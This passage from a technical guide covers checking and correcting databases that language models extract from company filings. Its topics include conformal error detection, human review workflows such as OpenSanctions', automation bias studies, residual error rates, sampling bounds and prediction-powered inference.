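SCAPE-Hyb raised the share of Spider queries that gave the right result from 11.6% without correction to 98.8%, an almost implausibly large improvement. All 15 queries on the contracts were right even though 2.1% of the values were still wrong, so the remaining errors must rarely have affected an answer. Spider and Bird may also be easier than real filings, because GPT-5 wrote their documents from the rows of existing tables.

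### What SCAPE guarantees

Chao and colleagues state a guarantee that SCAPE will flag each wrong value with a probability of at least 1 − α. With α at 0.05, it should catch at least 95% of errors. But step 4 counts all the labelled examples, including those with correct values, which changes what the 95% means.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 labelled values are wrong. The cells that SCAPE keeps must cover the correct label for about 950 of the 1,000. They could reach 95% coverage by covering the correct label for all 950 right values and none of the 50 wrong ones, and SCAPE could then accept every error.

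The published paper leaves the proof to a technical report. The preprint, *Relational Deep Dive* (2025), proves the guarantee, but for a different procedure. The proof assumes that all the calibration examples are errors, and its conclusion holds for a new error, whereas the formula and the algorithm use examples of both right and wrong values. The proof also assumes that the ranking of the cells is fixed beforehand, although SCAPE ranks them using the same examples it then counts.

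Coverage over all records gives a weak guarantee for the wrong ones. If at most a share α of all values lack coverage and a share r are wrong, then the share of errors missed is at most α/r. With α at 0.01 and r at 0.05, SCAPE would miss at most 20% of the errors. With the same r and α at 0.05 or above, there is no guarantee, because the limit reaches 100%.

Calibrating only on wrong examples fixes this, but it takes more labels. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 wrong examples, because with fewer, the required number, 0.95 × (n + 1) rounded up, is larger than n, the number of wrong examples available. If 5% of values are wrong, people would have to label about 380 values to find 19 errors, while SCAPE's whole calibration set has 150. Dividing the space into cells and ranking them separately would take even more labels.

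SCAPE-Hyb caught 82% to 89% of errors in the five tests, close to its 85% target. The classifiers had learned to recognise errors, so the worst case did not occur. These results apply only to the documents tested, so a company would have to repeat the measurement on its own filings.

Any such measurement or guarantee also assumes that new documents resemble the labelled ones. Chao and colleagues warn that it may fail when the two differ greatly. A detector calibrated on manufacturers' debt notes could miss errors in banks' notes, and a change in a form's units could produce a kind of error absent from the classifiers' training data.

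SCAPE also needs access to the model's hidden states, which in practice requires an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Providers of closed models usually return only text. *VERDICT* (2026), a paper on extracting data from documents, notes the same obstacle for other detectors of this kind. A team that extracts data with Claude or GPT would need a detector that uses the page and the output instead, such as Jin and colleagues'.

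### Reading a sample of the unflagged fields

In the example at the start of this section, the reviewers know that they corrected 450 errors, but not that 50 are left. If 300 errors were left in the 8,500 unflagged fields instead of 50, the reviewers would see the same results. They might conclude that the rule works well, because so many of the flagged fields were wrong.

Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged fields would show the difference. A sample of 500 would contain about three errors in the first database and about 18 in the second. The sample has to be random because reviewers who chose suspicious-looking fields would mostly repeat the work of the rule. They would skip the errors the rule is most likely to have missed, which are ordinary-looking values such as last year's balance.

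A sample of fields can't reveal omissions such as Halden's $15 million subsidiary loan, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of filings in full, including filings from which the models extracted nothing.

Reviewers should read these documents without the pipeline's selected passages and rules. When Gun had a stronger model recheck 500 documents using the same passages and prompt, it differed from the four original models on only 2.8% of the documents where they agreed. Five of the 16 misses occurred because the relevant clause was outside the selected passages, so that check could not have found them. Gun recommends sampling filings where the models agree on "yes", agree on "no" and disagree, with a known chance of selection for each. The corrected records can also serve as new labelled examples for a detector, including errors it failed to flag.

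## How reviewers check and correct records, and what they miss

After a review rule flags a record, a person checks it against the filing. Some errors still get through because reviewers accept wrong values that look reasonable and rarely find facts the model left out.

### Checking one record

Suppose the database records a revolver balance of $380,000,000 at 31 December 2025 for Halden Tools, the invented company from the earlier sections. The stored quotation is "Revolving credit facility 412.5 380.0". The review screen shows the record next to page 74 of the 10-K, with that line highlighted. The reviewer needs to see the whole table because the line has no year or unit.

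| Check | What the reviewer looks for | Halden's record |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Does the figure cover the whole group, one subsidiary or another company? | The whole group: correct |
| Period | Does the filing report a balance for this date? | Yes, for 31 December 2025: correct |
| Column | Which heading is above the number? | 380.0 is under "December 31, 2024": wrong |
| Unit | What are the currency and scale? | Dollars, in millions: correct |
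| Definition | Does the line mean the same as the field? | Both mean the amount outstanding: correct |

The first four checks mostly take careful reading. For the fifth, the reviewer needs the schema's description of the field and some accounting knowledge.

The reviewer then looks for a better source elsewhere in the filing. In the BioLargo example, a reviewer who saw only the balance sheet line might have accepted a figure that included accrued expenses. For Halden, a search for "revolv" leads to management's discussion on page 41, which confirms $412.5 million.

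SCILIRE, a system for building scientific datasets, helps with this search by finding the three paragraphs in the source that best match a value and putting the matching words in bold. It also shows how closely each value matches the document's text, according to *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026). That signal would mislead a reviewer checking the Halden record, because 380.0 matches the filing exactly.

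Finally, the reviewer accepts, edits or rejects the record. Here the reviewer should change the amount to $412,500,000 and give "wrong column" as the reason. Rejection is for records that should not exist, such as a second copy of the same loan. The reviewer should also read the rest of the debt note. One sentence there mentions the $15 million loan to a subsidiary, but there is no record of that loan to review.

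### How OpenSanctions does it

OpenSanctions publishes a database of people and companies that are under sanctions or otherwise of interest to investigators. Businesses use it to screen customers. In 2025 OpenSanctions launched a review tool and a collection of enforcement notices, in which agencies such as the SEC announce fines and settlements. Language models extract names and details from these notices. Under the policy described in *Launching our enforcements collection*, a person reviews everything a model extracts before it is published. The collection started with seven datasets and over 20,000 entities.

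A June 2025 notice from the US sanctions office announced a penalty of about $216 million against GVA Capital, a venture capital firm, over its involvement with the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov. The model has to record GVA Capital as the penalised party and leave out "bystanders" such as the sanctions office. This is similar to checking the entity in a financial record.

Analysts see the source and the extracted data side by side and can edit the data before accepting them. OpenSanctions' *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* gives examples of the errors they find. When one article did not name a suspect, the model created a person with a placeholder name, although the prompt told it to leave out unnamed people. In another case it invented a birth date, a birthplace and a family relationship. It also dropped "jr" from a name and missed an alias. Some datasets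 needed a handful of corrections and others needed hundreds.

The procedure would also apply to company filings, but it would be harder to carry out. An analyst can usually read a whole press release and notice that an alias is missing, but cannot reread a 10-K for every record. OpenSanctions' experience shows that full review is practical for short notices, but it does not report how many errors its analysts miss, so the accuracy of the reviewed records is unclear.

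### What happens to a correction

The change log keeps Halden's old amount of $380,000,000 next to the corrected one, with the reviewer's name and reason. Users can check the old amount to see why a query run last week gave a different answer.

OpenSanctions stores each value in its own row, with the cleaned value next to the original, according to its *Statement data model*. A newer field, "origin", records how the value arose. According to a forum reply in OpenSanctions' *How to retrieve source URLs and evidence metadata for entity properties*, this field can hold the name of a model, or the word "patch" if someone overrode the data by hand. The word "patch" doesn't show who made the change or why.

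If a reviewer types a correction directly into the table, the next run of the model can overwrite it. OpenSanctions avoids this by reapplying accepted reviews each time its program collects the source. Its developer documentation gives the example of a bank listed as "THE NATIONAL BANK PLC (FORMERLY AL RAFAH MICROFINANCE BANK)", which a model proposed splitting into a current and a previous name. The database kept the original text until an analyst accepted the proposal, and the next run put the two names in the right fields.

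For Halden, the software should attach the correction to the filing's accession number, the field and the quoted text rather than to a row number, which can change. If a new model again returns $380 million, the correction still applies. If it returns $412.5 million, it matches the correction. Any other answer, such as the $1.0 billion credit limit, should go back to a reviewer, because the original reviewer or the model may have misinterpreted the field. A change in the field's definition should also reopen the correction.

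**Updating answers.** The correction raises the total for all revolvers by $32.5 million. Anyone who runs the query again gets the new total, but a figure already copied into a report stays wrong. The database should therefore save the queries behind stored answers, rerun them after a correction and alert the people who used the results. Tracking only the rows behind each old answer would miss some changes. For example, Halden belongs on a list of companies with revolvers above $400 million only after the correction, so its row would not have been tracked for the old list.

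If reviewers keep giving "wrong column" as the reason for a correction, the team should change the prompt or add a rule, then rerun the affected filings. It can test the change on the stored corrections, as OpenSanctions plans to do with its own. The test should also include records that reviewers accepted, because a new prompt can introduce errors in values that were right.

A new rule can also introduce errors. An OpenSanctions developer noted in the settings for one dataset that 2,913 names had a slash in "A/S", a type of company, and one had it in "C/O". The setting allows slashes, which apparently spares analysts almost 3,000 needless reviews but leaves one doubtful name unreviewed.

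### Restated figures

Companies sometimes change published figures by filing an amended report or giving a different figure for the previous year in their next one. Suppose Halden's 10-K for 2026 gives the balance at the end of 2025 as $427.5 million, because the company now includes the $15 million subsidiary loan in that line. The 10-K for 2025 still has $412.5 million. Both records are accurate, and a reviewer who changed the older one to match the newer would erase the figure investors had at the time.

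The database should keep both records with their filing dates and mark the later one as current. Someone testing whether an investment strategy would have worked in 2026 needs the $412.5 million figure, and someone measuring growth from 2025 to 2026 probably needs the $427.5 million figure. Every query has to select only one of the records, or it will count the loan twice. The reviewer's earlier correction applies only to the 10-K for 2025 and must not overwrite the restated figure.

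Sanctions lists change over time. OpenSanctions publishes the latest version of each list and keeps an archive of old versions, with files that identify removals. After the United Nations removed someone from its list, some governments probably still had the name in their own copies. A reviewer of financial data can also rely on an outdated source by confirming a figure against an old press release after the company has restated it.

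### How much time provenance saves

A link to the source saves a reviewer from searching the filing for a figure, but the reviewer still has to decide what the figure means and look for facts missing from the database. Joshi and colleagues claim that the quotations in SLIDERS make review much faster, but they did not time anyone to test this. No controlled trial seems to have timed people checking records from company filings with and without links. The closest evidence comes from basketball and medicine.

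*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 60 people checked GPT-4's summaries of basketball games against tables of statistics. In some summaries, the researchers had replaced one figure with another at most two units away. Each person checked four summaries, two of which had links that showed where a number came from. The links reduced the average checking time by 20%. People found errors equally often with and without links, but they were 5% more confident with them.

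The time saved could be greater for a long filing, where finding the right page takes longer than finding a cell in a table. The extra confidence is a concern because it came with no gain in accuracy.

The medical evidence comes from systematic reviews, which combine the studies on a question. To write one, researchers copy data from each article into a form. The Data Abstraction Assistant is a program that links each item in the form to its place in the article. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) tested it with 26 pairs of people, who used each of three methods on two articles:

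| Method | Errors | Time per article |
|---|---|---|
| One person extracts and adds links, another checks | 17% | 20 minutes longer than without links |
| One person extracts without links, another checks | 16% | The shortest |
| Two people extract separately and settle differences | 15% | 46 minutes longer than with links |

An earlier report on the trial, by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, is more favourably titled *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*. It gives a time of about 90 minutes per article for both checking methods. The trial's final analysis found that the tool saved time only compared with double extraction.

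The extra 20 minutes may have gone into adding the links, since the times included both people's work. A language model supplies the links itself, so a reviewer of its records would not have to add them. But the trial provides no evidence that links reduce errors. The odds of an error were 8% higher with links than without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Other medical studies have compared extraction by hand with checking and correcting a program's output. The largest, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), covered 63 studies in six ongoing reviews and used older versions of Anthropic's Claude. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which five reviewers used summaries from OpenAI's o3.

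The other three studies used different tools. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* covers two reviews. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers worked with and without the output of LEADS, a model for medical articles. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* tested ExaCT, an older text-mining tool, on 75 trials.

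| Tool | By hand | With the tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet | | 41 minutes less per study |
| Custom ChatGPT | About 36 minutes per study | Under 14 minutes |
| o3 | 34.5 minutes per article | 27.5 minutes |
| LEADS | 113.9 seconds per task | 83.3 seconds |
| ExaCT | 16.4 minutes per trial | 13.8 minutes |

All five studies found a saving, though its size varied widely. The o3 result could be due to chance, since the adjusted saving was 7.9 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved. The reviewers in that trial also had to assess each article and propose a clinical action, and the model didn't help with either.

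The ExaCT study suggests that review time depends heavily on the quality of the first draft. A second reviewer needed 8.0 minutes to verify a colleague's extraction, while a reviewer needed 13.8 minutes to check and amend the tool's. Much of the extra time probably went to corrections.

These savings are only a rough guide for finance because the tasks differ. Medical reviewers extract details such as study design and participant characteristics, often as text, from articles much shorter than a 10-K. Financial reviewers mostly check numbers, whose meaning may depend on definitions many pages away. Links should save more searching in a long filing, but looking for omissions also takes longer.

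### What finance staff say about checking

Surveys suggest that checking takes up much of the time that AI saves. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports on a 2026 survey by Sage, which sells accounting software. The survey found that 48% of finance professionals spend at least 15 hours a week on verification, and 19% spend more than 30. Of the respondents, 26% said that working out how a model had reached its conclusions used up more than a quarter of the expected productivity gain.

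In a survey by Foxit, which sells document software, executives estimated that AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and that they spent 4 hours and 20 minutes checking its output. Other users reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours and 50 minutes checking, a net loss of about 14 minutes a week.

The respondents estimated their own hours, and Sage counts debugging and governance reviews as verification, as well as comparing figures with sources. Sage also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its report recommends tools whose output is easy to review and explain. The surveys show that many finance staff find checking a burden, but the estimated hours are too uncertain to use for planning. The surveys also don't show how many errors the checking found.

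### Which errors reviewers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people in the United States, using a task similar to checking a financial database. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a value "according to the AI" above it, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen these values themselves to control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

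| Error in the suggested value | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits, such as two digits swapped | 82% |
| Right table, but wrong year or type of emissions | About 77% |
| Value that broke one of the task's rules | 31% |

Every screen showed the rules at the bottom, including that a value had to cover the whole company and be in tonnes. Participants rejected correct values when they didn't understand the definition. To see that a value in a BlackBerry table was correct, they had to know two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% judged it correctly.

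If reviewers of the Halden record did as well as these participants, about three in four would notice the 2024 balance under the 2025 date, and fewer than one in three would notice the credit limit stored as the balance. Financial analysts should do better, since the participants were not specialists. But automatic checks remove many misread digits before anyone reviews a record, so more of the remaining errors are kinds that people are worse at catching.

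Beck and colleagues showed every participant a suggested answer, so their experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one. The medical studies compared work with and without a model, and the data were slightly better with one. Gartlehner and colleagues found errors in 9.0% of items when people checked Claude's output and in 11.0% when people worked without a model. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. In the LEADS pilot, accuracy was 80% without a model and 85% with one, but only two people took part.

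Seeing a program's answer first does not seem to make the data worse overall, although it may change which errors remain. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research which found that errors are more systematic when people correct a program's suggestions than when they work alone. Random errors partly cancel out in a total, but a repeated error, such as storing credit limits as balances, pushes the total in one direction. Two reviewers who see the same suggestion may also accept the same error, so their agreement is poor evidence of accuracy.

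Missing items were the most common error in both groups in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues. After review, the model-assisted data had 99.2% precision and 89.4% recall, meaning that almost all the values in the table were right but about one item in ten was missing. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) reports the same pattern in the output of several models, and prompts tailored to the task raised recall by up to 15%. A better prompt may therefore recover more missing items than a more careful check of existing records.

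Incorrect items can be more common than missing ones. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study of extraction from medical and economic research, 13.35% of items were incorrect and 7.92% were missing. Costs were the worst category, with 25.37% incorrect, and are the closest to the contents of a financial database.

In both experiments on checking, the material contained far more errors than a good database would. About half of the basketball summaries contained an error, as did four of the seven scored emissions tables. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare in other search tasks, such as screening X-ray images of luggage. A reviewer who has just accepted a hundred correct records may therefore do worse than the participants in these experiments. Participants also checked only four summaries or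 ten tables, so neither experiment tested fatigue over a full working day.

A good review rule reduces this problem because it concentrates the errors in the records that people see.

### Which remedies work

Beck and colleagues found no clear effect from offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, so a few early mistakes did not make people more careful.

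The third change required half of the participants to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This led them to reject fewer suggestions, so they accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for other factors.

Review screens usually have the same imbalance, because accepting a value takes one click while editing it means entering a new value and a reason. A screen could even out the effort by requiring the reviewer to click on the column heading and the units statement before accepting. This would also direct attention to the parts of the page that reveal many errors. The idea fits the experiment's result, but Beck and colleagues did not test it.

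Attitudes to AI and automation mattered more than any of the three changes. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about these attitudes a week earlier, and the more sceptical ones accepted fewer wrong values. The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between people could explain part of the result.

A team can measure its reviewers' accuracy by adding records with known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Reviewers who catch 82% of swapped digits might catch only 31% of wrong definitions, so a test with only swapped digits would greatly overstate their accuracy. The team must also remove the planted records afterwards.

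Another remedy is independent re-entry, in which a second person extracts the value without seeing the first answer. Involving a second person seems to reduce errors a great deal. Training slides from Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, give error rates of 34% to 36% for one person working alone. In the 2019 trial, where a second person always took part, the rates were 15% to 17%. These figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough.

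Whether the second person checks the existing data or extracts it independently matters much less. In the trial, independent extraction left errors in 15% of items and checking left errors in 16%, but independent extraction took roughly 66 minutes longer per article. The trial's conclusion was that independent extraction may be necessary only for complex items. A financial database could apply this by using independent extraction for loan balances and covenant limits, where definitions cause problems, and checking for total assets.

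Re-entry doesn't catch errors that the reviewer and the model both make, and a vague field description can mislead both in the same way. Each field should have a clear definition with worked examples before a second extraction.

### How many errors remain

The residual error rate is the share of records still wrong after all checking and correction. Let p be the share of records that are wrong before review, f the share of those errors that the review rule flags, and c the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct. The residual error rate is then:

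r = p × (1 − f × c)

If 5% of records are wrong, the rule flags 90% of the errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, then r = 5% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 1.4%. In a database of 10,000 records:

| | Wrong records |
|---|---|
| Before review | 500 |
| Flagged and corrected | 360 |
| Flagged, but the reviewer missed the error | 90 |
| Never flagged | 50 |
| Still wrong | 140 |

Most of the remaining errors are in records that a person has checked. In the earlier example, where the rule flags 1,500 records, 90 of them (6%) are still wrong after review. Only 50 (0.6%) of the 8,500 records that nobody read are wrong. Records labeled "reviewed" would therefore have ten times the error rate of the rest.

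The residual error rate depends heavily on the catch rate, c. With the catch rates that Beck and colleagues measured, it would be 1.3% if all the errors were wrong digits, 1.5% if they were wrong years and 3.6% if they were wrong definitions. Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct records. If they wrongly changed 2% of the 1,050 correct records among those flagged, they would add 21 errors and raise the residual error rate from 1.4% to 1.6%.

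The same numbers can help decide where to add more checking. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. At that speed, reviewing 1,500 flagged records takes 20 hours and corrects 360 errors, or one every 3.3 minutes. Reviewing the other 8,500 would take another 113 hours and correct at most 40 errors, or one every 2.8 hours.

A second person could instead review the same 1,500 flagged records. If this person also caught 80% of the errors, another 20 hours of work would correct 72 of the 90 that the first reviewer missed, and the residual error rate would fall to about 0.7%. The gain would be smaller if both reviewers misunderstood the same definition.

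None of these figures include omissions, because a rule can't flag a record that doesn't exist. If the database had the 89.4% recall that Gartlehner and colleagues found after human review, it would be missing more than 1,000 facts, compared with 140 wrong records.

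## When a database can be used without checking every record

A database that still has 140 wrong records out of 10,000 after review can be reliable for some questions and very unreliable for others, depending on how many records the answer uses and how much a single record can change it.

### How one wrong debt changes the answer

Suppose 100 companies each owe $200 million. One company's filing lists the debt as 200,000 under the heading "in thousands", but the model reads the heading as "in millions" and stores $200 billion.

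| Question | Correct answer | Answer from the database |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average debt? | $200 million | About $2.2 billion |
| What is the total debt? | $20 billion | $219.8 billion |
| What is the median debt? | $200 million | $200 million |
| How many companies owe more than $100 million? | 100 | 100 |
| Who owes most? | Nobody, since all are equal | The company with the wrong record |

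One record in a hundred is wrong, but the average is eleven times too high. The median, the middle value when the debts are sorted by size, would stay at $200 million until half the debts were too high. An analyst who wants to know what a typical company owes can therefore use the median with far less checking.

Some answers need every value to be right. If each of 100 values is 99% likely to be right and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 37%. But extraction errors often occur in groups, for example when a form changes its unit and the model misreads every copy. The chance that all 100 are right is then higher than 37%, but when errors occur, they affect many values at once.

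A single error can change the lowest value in a database as easily as the highest. Joshi and colleagues built their FinQ100 table to find the company with the lowest long-term borrowing, and one failed extraction stored as zero could make the wrong company appear to have the lowest.

Comparisons between groups go wrong when errors are more common in one group than in the other. Suppose half of small companies and half of large ones disclose a debt covenant, but the model misses one in five of the small companies' covenants. The database then shows a rate of 40% for small companies and 50% for large ones, when the true rates are equal. This happens even though 95% of the records are right, if the two groups are the same size.

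In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated using labels that were 90% accurate in a regression, which estimates how one variable changes with others. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only 40% of the time because they allowed for chance but not for wrong labels.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, had five OpenAI models label news headlines from 2019 about 6,000 listed companies as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts with each model. They then estimated how the labels related to stock returns. The size of the estimated relationship, and sometimes its direction, depended on the model and the prompt. A researcher could not tell which estimate to believe without having some headlines labelled by hand.

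### Checking only the rows behind an answer

A reviewer who cares about one answer can start with its why-provenance, the set of rows that produced it. *Query-Guided Resolution in Uncertain Databases* (Drien, Freiman and colleagues) describes a program that picks the rows to check that will settle the answer soonest.

Their example is a small database with 16 rows about company takeovers, founders and the founders' education. A query asking which companies have been taken over since 2017 and where their founders studied returns four answers. Every answer depends on one of two takeover rows, so it makes sense for the program to ask an expert about those first. If both are wrong, all four answers are wrong, and the expert is finished after two checks. If a takeover row is right, one correct founder row and one correct education row are enough to confirm an answer. The program also uses earlier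 checks to estimate which rows are likely to be wrong.

This method works well for lists, but Drien and colleagues designed it for queries that select and combine rows, not for totals or averages. It also treats each row as entirely right or wrong, whereas a financial record often has the right company and the wrong amount. Halden Tools, the invented company from the earlier sections, was missing from a list of companies with revolvers above $400 million because the database stored last year's $380 million as its balance. A reviewer who checks only the rows behind that list will never see Halden's record.

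Finding the company that owes the most has the same problem. Checking the top record shows whether that company's debt is correct, but another company could owe more if the model recorded its debt at a thousandth of the actual amount.

Omitted rows are harder still, because provenance can't point to a row that isn't in the database. *QOCO*, by Bergman, Milo and colleagues, shows the difference with a football database that contains errors. A query for European teams that have won the World Cup at least twice returns Germany and Spain, wrongly including Spain and omitting Italy.

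To remove Spain from the list, their program starts with the four rows that put it there. One places Spain in Europe, and the other three record wins in 1994, 1998 and 2010, any two of which are enough for the query. The program first asks an expert about the European row, because Spain can't be on the list without it, and the expert confirms it. The program then picks a win at random, say 2010, and the expert confirms that too. Spain can now be a wrong answer only if both other wins are false, so the program deletes them without asking anything else.

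The existing rows don't lead the program to Italy because its 1982 win and the row placing it in Europe are both missing. The program therefore has to ask people separately whether any team is absent from the list. Football fans can answer that from memory, but few people could name every company with a revolver above $400 million. For financial data, someone has to check the filings, including those with no record in the table.

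### What a sample can prove

When an answer depends on thousands of records, a reviewer can check a random sample and estimate how many of the rest are wrong. If a fraction p of the records is wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen records are all correct is about (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, that chance is about 5%. A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 records can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

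If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen records and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, or about 100 errors in a database of 10,000 records. Ruling out 10 or more errors with the same confidence would take about 2,600 checks with no errors found, which is about a quarter of the database. If the reviewer finds three errors in the 300 records, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%.

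When a check finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of records checked gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate, which is 2.5% for 120 records. In the covenant study, Gun reports a limit of 3.0% for a group in which readers checked 120 filings and found no omissions of one type. That figure is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious.

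These limits hold only if the reviewer notices every error in the sample. In the emissions experiment in the previous section, people caught only 31% of values that broke a rule of the task. If financial reviewers were no better at catching wrong definitions, finding none in a sample of 300 would show only that such errors affect less than about 3% of records.

Sampling each part of a database separately can reveal problems that a single overall error rate hides. Suppose 9,500 records come from the main financial statements, with 0.2% wrong, and 500 come from debt notes, with 15% wrong. The overall error rate is 0.94%, which may look acceptable, but someone who queries only debt would get a wrong value about one time in seven. A random sample of 300 from the whole database would include only about 15 records from the notes, too few to measure their error rate. A separate sample of 300 from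 the notes would contain about 45 errors.

Error rates often differ between types of filing. Among filings where the covenant models found no limit, missed limits were over four times as common when a debt contract was attached. Error rates also vary by field, because total assets, for example, are easier to define than an amount outstanding. They vary by period because forms and tagging rules change. Teams should therefore sample each filing type, period and field separately, then weight the results by the number of records in each group to get an overall error rate.

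Doing 300 checks for every combination of filing type, period and field quickly becomes impractical. Two filing types, five periods and twenty fields make 200 groups, which would require 60,000 checks, six times the size of the database. A team can combine groups in which it expects similar errors and do most of its checks on the fields people query.

Checking 300 records from 300 filings gives more information about the database than checking every record in ten filings, because one misread heading can make all the values extracted from a filing wrong. Finding omissions still requires someone to read a sample of filings in full.

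### Correcting an average from a checked sample

The checked sample can also correct the database's answer. Suppose a model has read 10,000 annual reports and flagged 40% of them as mentioning an economic shock. A person checks 400 reports at random and finds 12 that the model should not have flagged and 32 that it missed. The corrected share is:

corrected average = model's average over all records + average of (human value − model value) in the sample

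With a flag stored as 1 and no flag as 0, each miss adds 1 to the sum of differences and each false flag subtracts 1:

40% + (32 − 12) / 400 = 40% + 5% = 45%

Each checked report can also be treated as representing 25 reports in the database, so the 32 misses represent about 800 reports and the 12 false flags about 300. The model flagged 4,000, so the corrected number is 4,000 + 800 − 300, or 4,500.

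Survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends it to medians, regressions and other quantities. The resulting confidence intervals are valid however bad the model is, though a poor model makes them wider.

In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 48%. The 400 human labels alone would also give a valid answer, but with an interval of about 40% to 50%, and narrowing it to the same width would take roughly 900 checks. As a rule of thumb for planning, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimates that the correction reduces the number of checks needed by a fraction roughly equal to R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model's values explain. Here R² is about 0.6, and the correction reduces the number of checks by a little over half.

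If the model's values are poor enough, the correction makes the interval wider than the one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight to give the model's values, from none to the full weight in the formula above.

Replacing only the 44 wrong values found in the sample and recalculating raises the share from 40% to just 40.2%, because about 1,050 similar errors remain in the reports that nobody checked. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares this shortcut with proper corrections and warns that the shortcut can leave a bias.

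For the same reason, the correction does not fix any record outside the sample. It estimates that the model missed about 800 reports, but identifies only 32 of them. The 45% is a better estimate of how common shocks are, but the database's entry on whether Halden mentions one is no more reliable than before. Egami and colleagues make the same distinction between explaining a collection of documents and classifying each one.

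**Very large values.** The method is less reliable for amounts, because one very large error can distort the correction. Suppose 10,000 companies each owe $200 million, but the database records one of the debts as $200 billion. The average debt in the database is then about $220 million. A random sample of 400 records has a 96% chance of missing the error, which leaves the average uncorrected. In the other 4% of samples, the error is counted 25 times, because each sampled record stands for 25 in the database, and the "corrected" average is about minus $280 million. Across all possible samples, the results average out to the true $200 million, but no single sample gives that figure.

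The remedy is to check every unusually large value and sample the rest. *Stale View Cleaning* (2015) similarly handles outliers separately when answering database queries. It builds on *A Sample-and-Clean Framework for Fast and Accurate Query Processing on Dirty Data* (2014), which cleans a sample of rows to correct sums, counts and averages. The later paper also deals with rows that are missing or should not exist. A team could sample companies instead of rows and rebuild each sampled company's records from its filings, so that the correction also accounts for omissions and duplicates.

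### What the correction requires

Every record must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human checking. The chances can differ, so a team may check one in ten debt notes and one in a hundred balance sheets, as long as it weights each checked record accordingly. Egami and colleagues show that the correction for regressions then works however biased the model's labels are. The correction fails if people check only the records that a review rule flags, because the unflagged records have no chance of selection and their errors never enter the calculation.

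The team must also keep the checked records it uses for the correction separate from those it used to improve the prompt. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method is valid only if the model's predictions do not depend on the data used for the correction. If the team rewrites the prompt until the model gets 400 checked reports right, the model will be more accurate on those 400 than on the other 9,600, and the correction will be too small. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using a checked sample both to choose a model and prompt and to correct the result, but it is safer to split the sample and use one part for each.

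The values that humans record also have to be right, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a two-stage correction. Ordinary reviewers label a random sample, and an expert decides the correct labels for a random subset of it. The expert's decisions correct the reviewers' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the model's.

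The expert can spend most of their time on records where reviewers disagree, but must also check some where they agree, because two reviewers can make the same mistake. In experiments with simulated data and Wikipedia comments, the method reduced the typical error of the estimate by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's decisions, provided the reviewers' labels were informative. The method treats the expert's decisions as always correct, so an expert who misunderstands the field will bias the estimate.

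### One set of model responses, many answers

All these methods measure a database against a definition of what it should contain. In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun shows how much the definition matters. Four models had read 15,600 annual reports from 2000 to 2025 and listed the economic shocks mentioned in each report. Gun kept their stored responses and changed only the rules that turned them into data.

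For each part of a filing, a model returned three lists: risk factors, shocks that had already affected the company, and shocks it expected. The original software rejected the whole response if any item was faulty. In Skyworks Solutions' filing, one model found one current or past shock and no future ones, and both lists passed their checks. But 4 of its 32 quotations about risk factors failed because they were split across bullet points, so the software rejected all three lists.

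The result for shocks at Skyworks is then missing rather than zero, because the model had found a shock. Gun's alternative is to accept or reject each list separately, which would give Skyworks a 1 for current or past shocks and a 0 for future ones.

In an example with 100 filings, the software accepts 80 responses, and 60 of these contain a shock. Counting the 20 rejected responses as zeros gives an average of 60%, which may be too low but can't be too high. Leaving them out gives 75%, which could be too high or too low. The data show only that the share of responses with a shock is between 60% and 80%, depending on how many of the rejected ones contain a shock.

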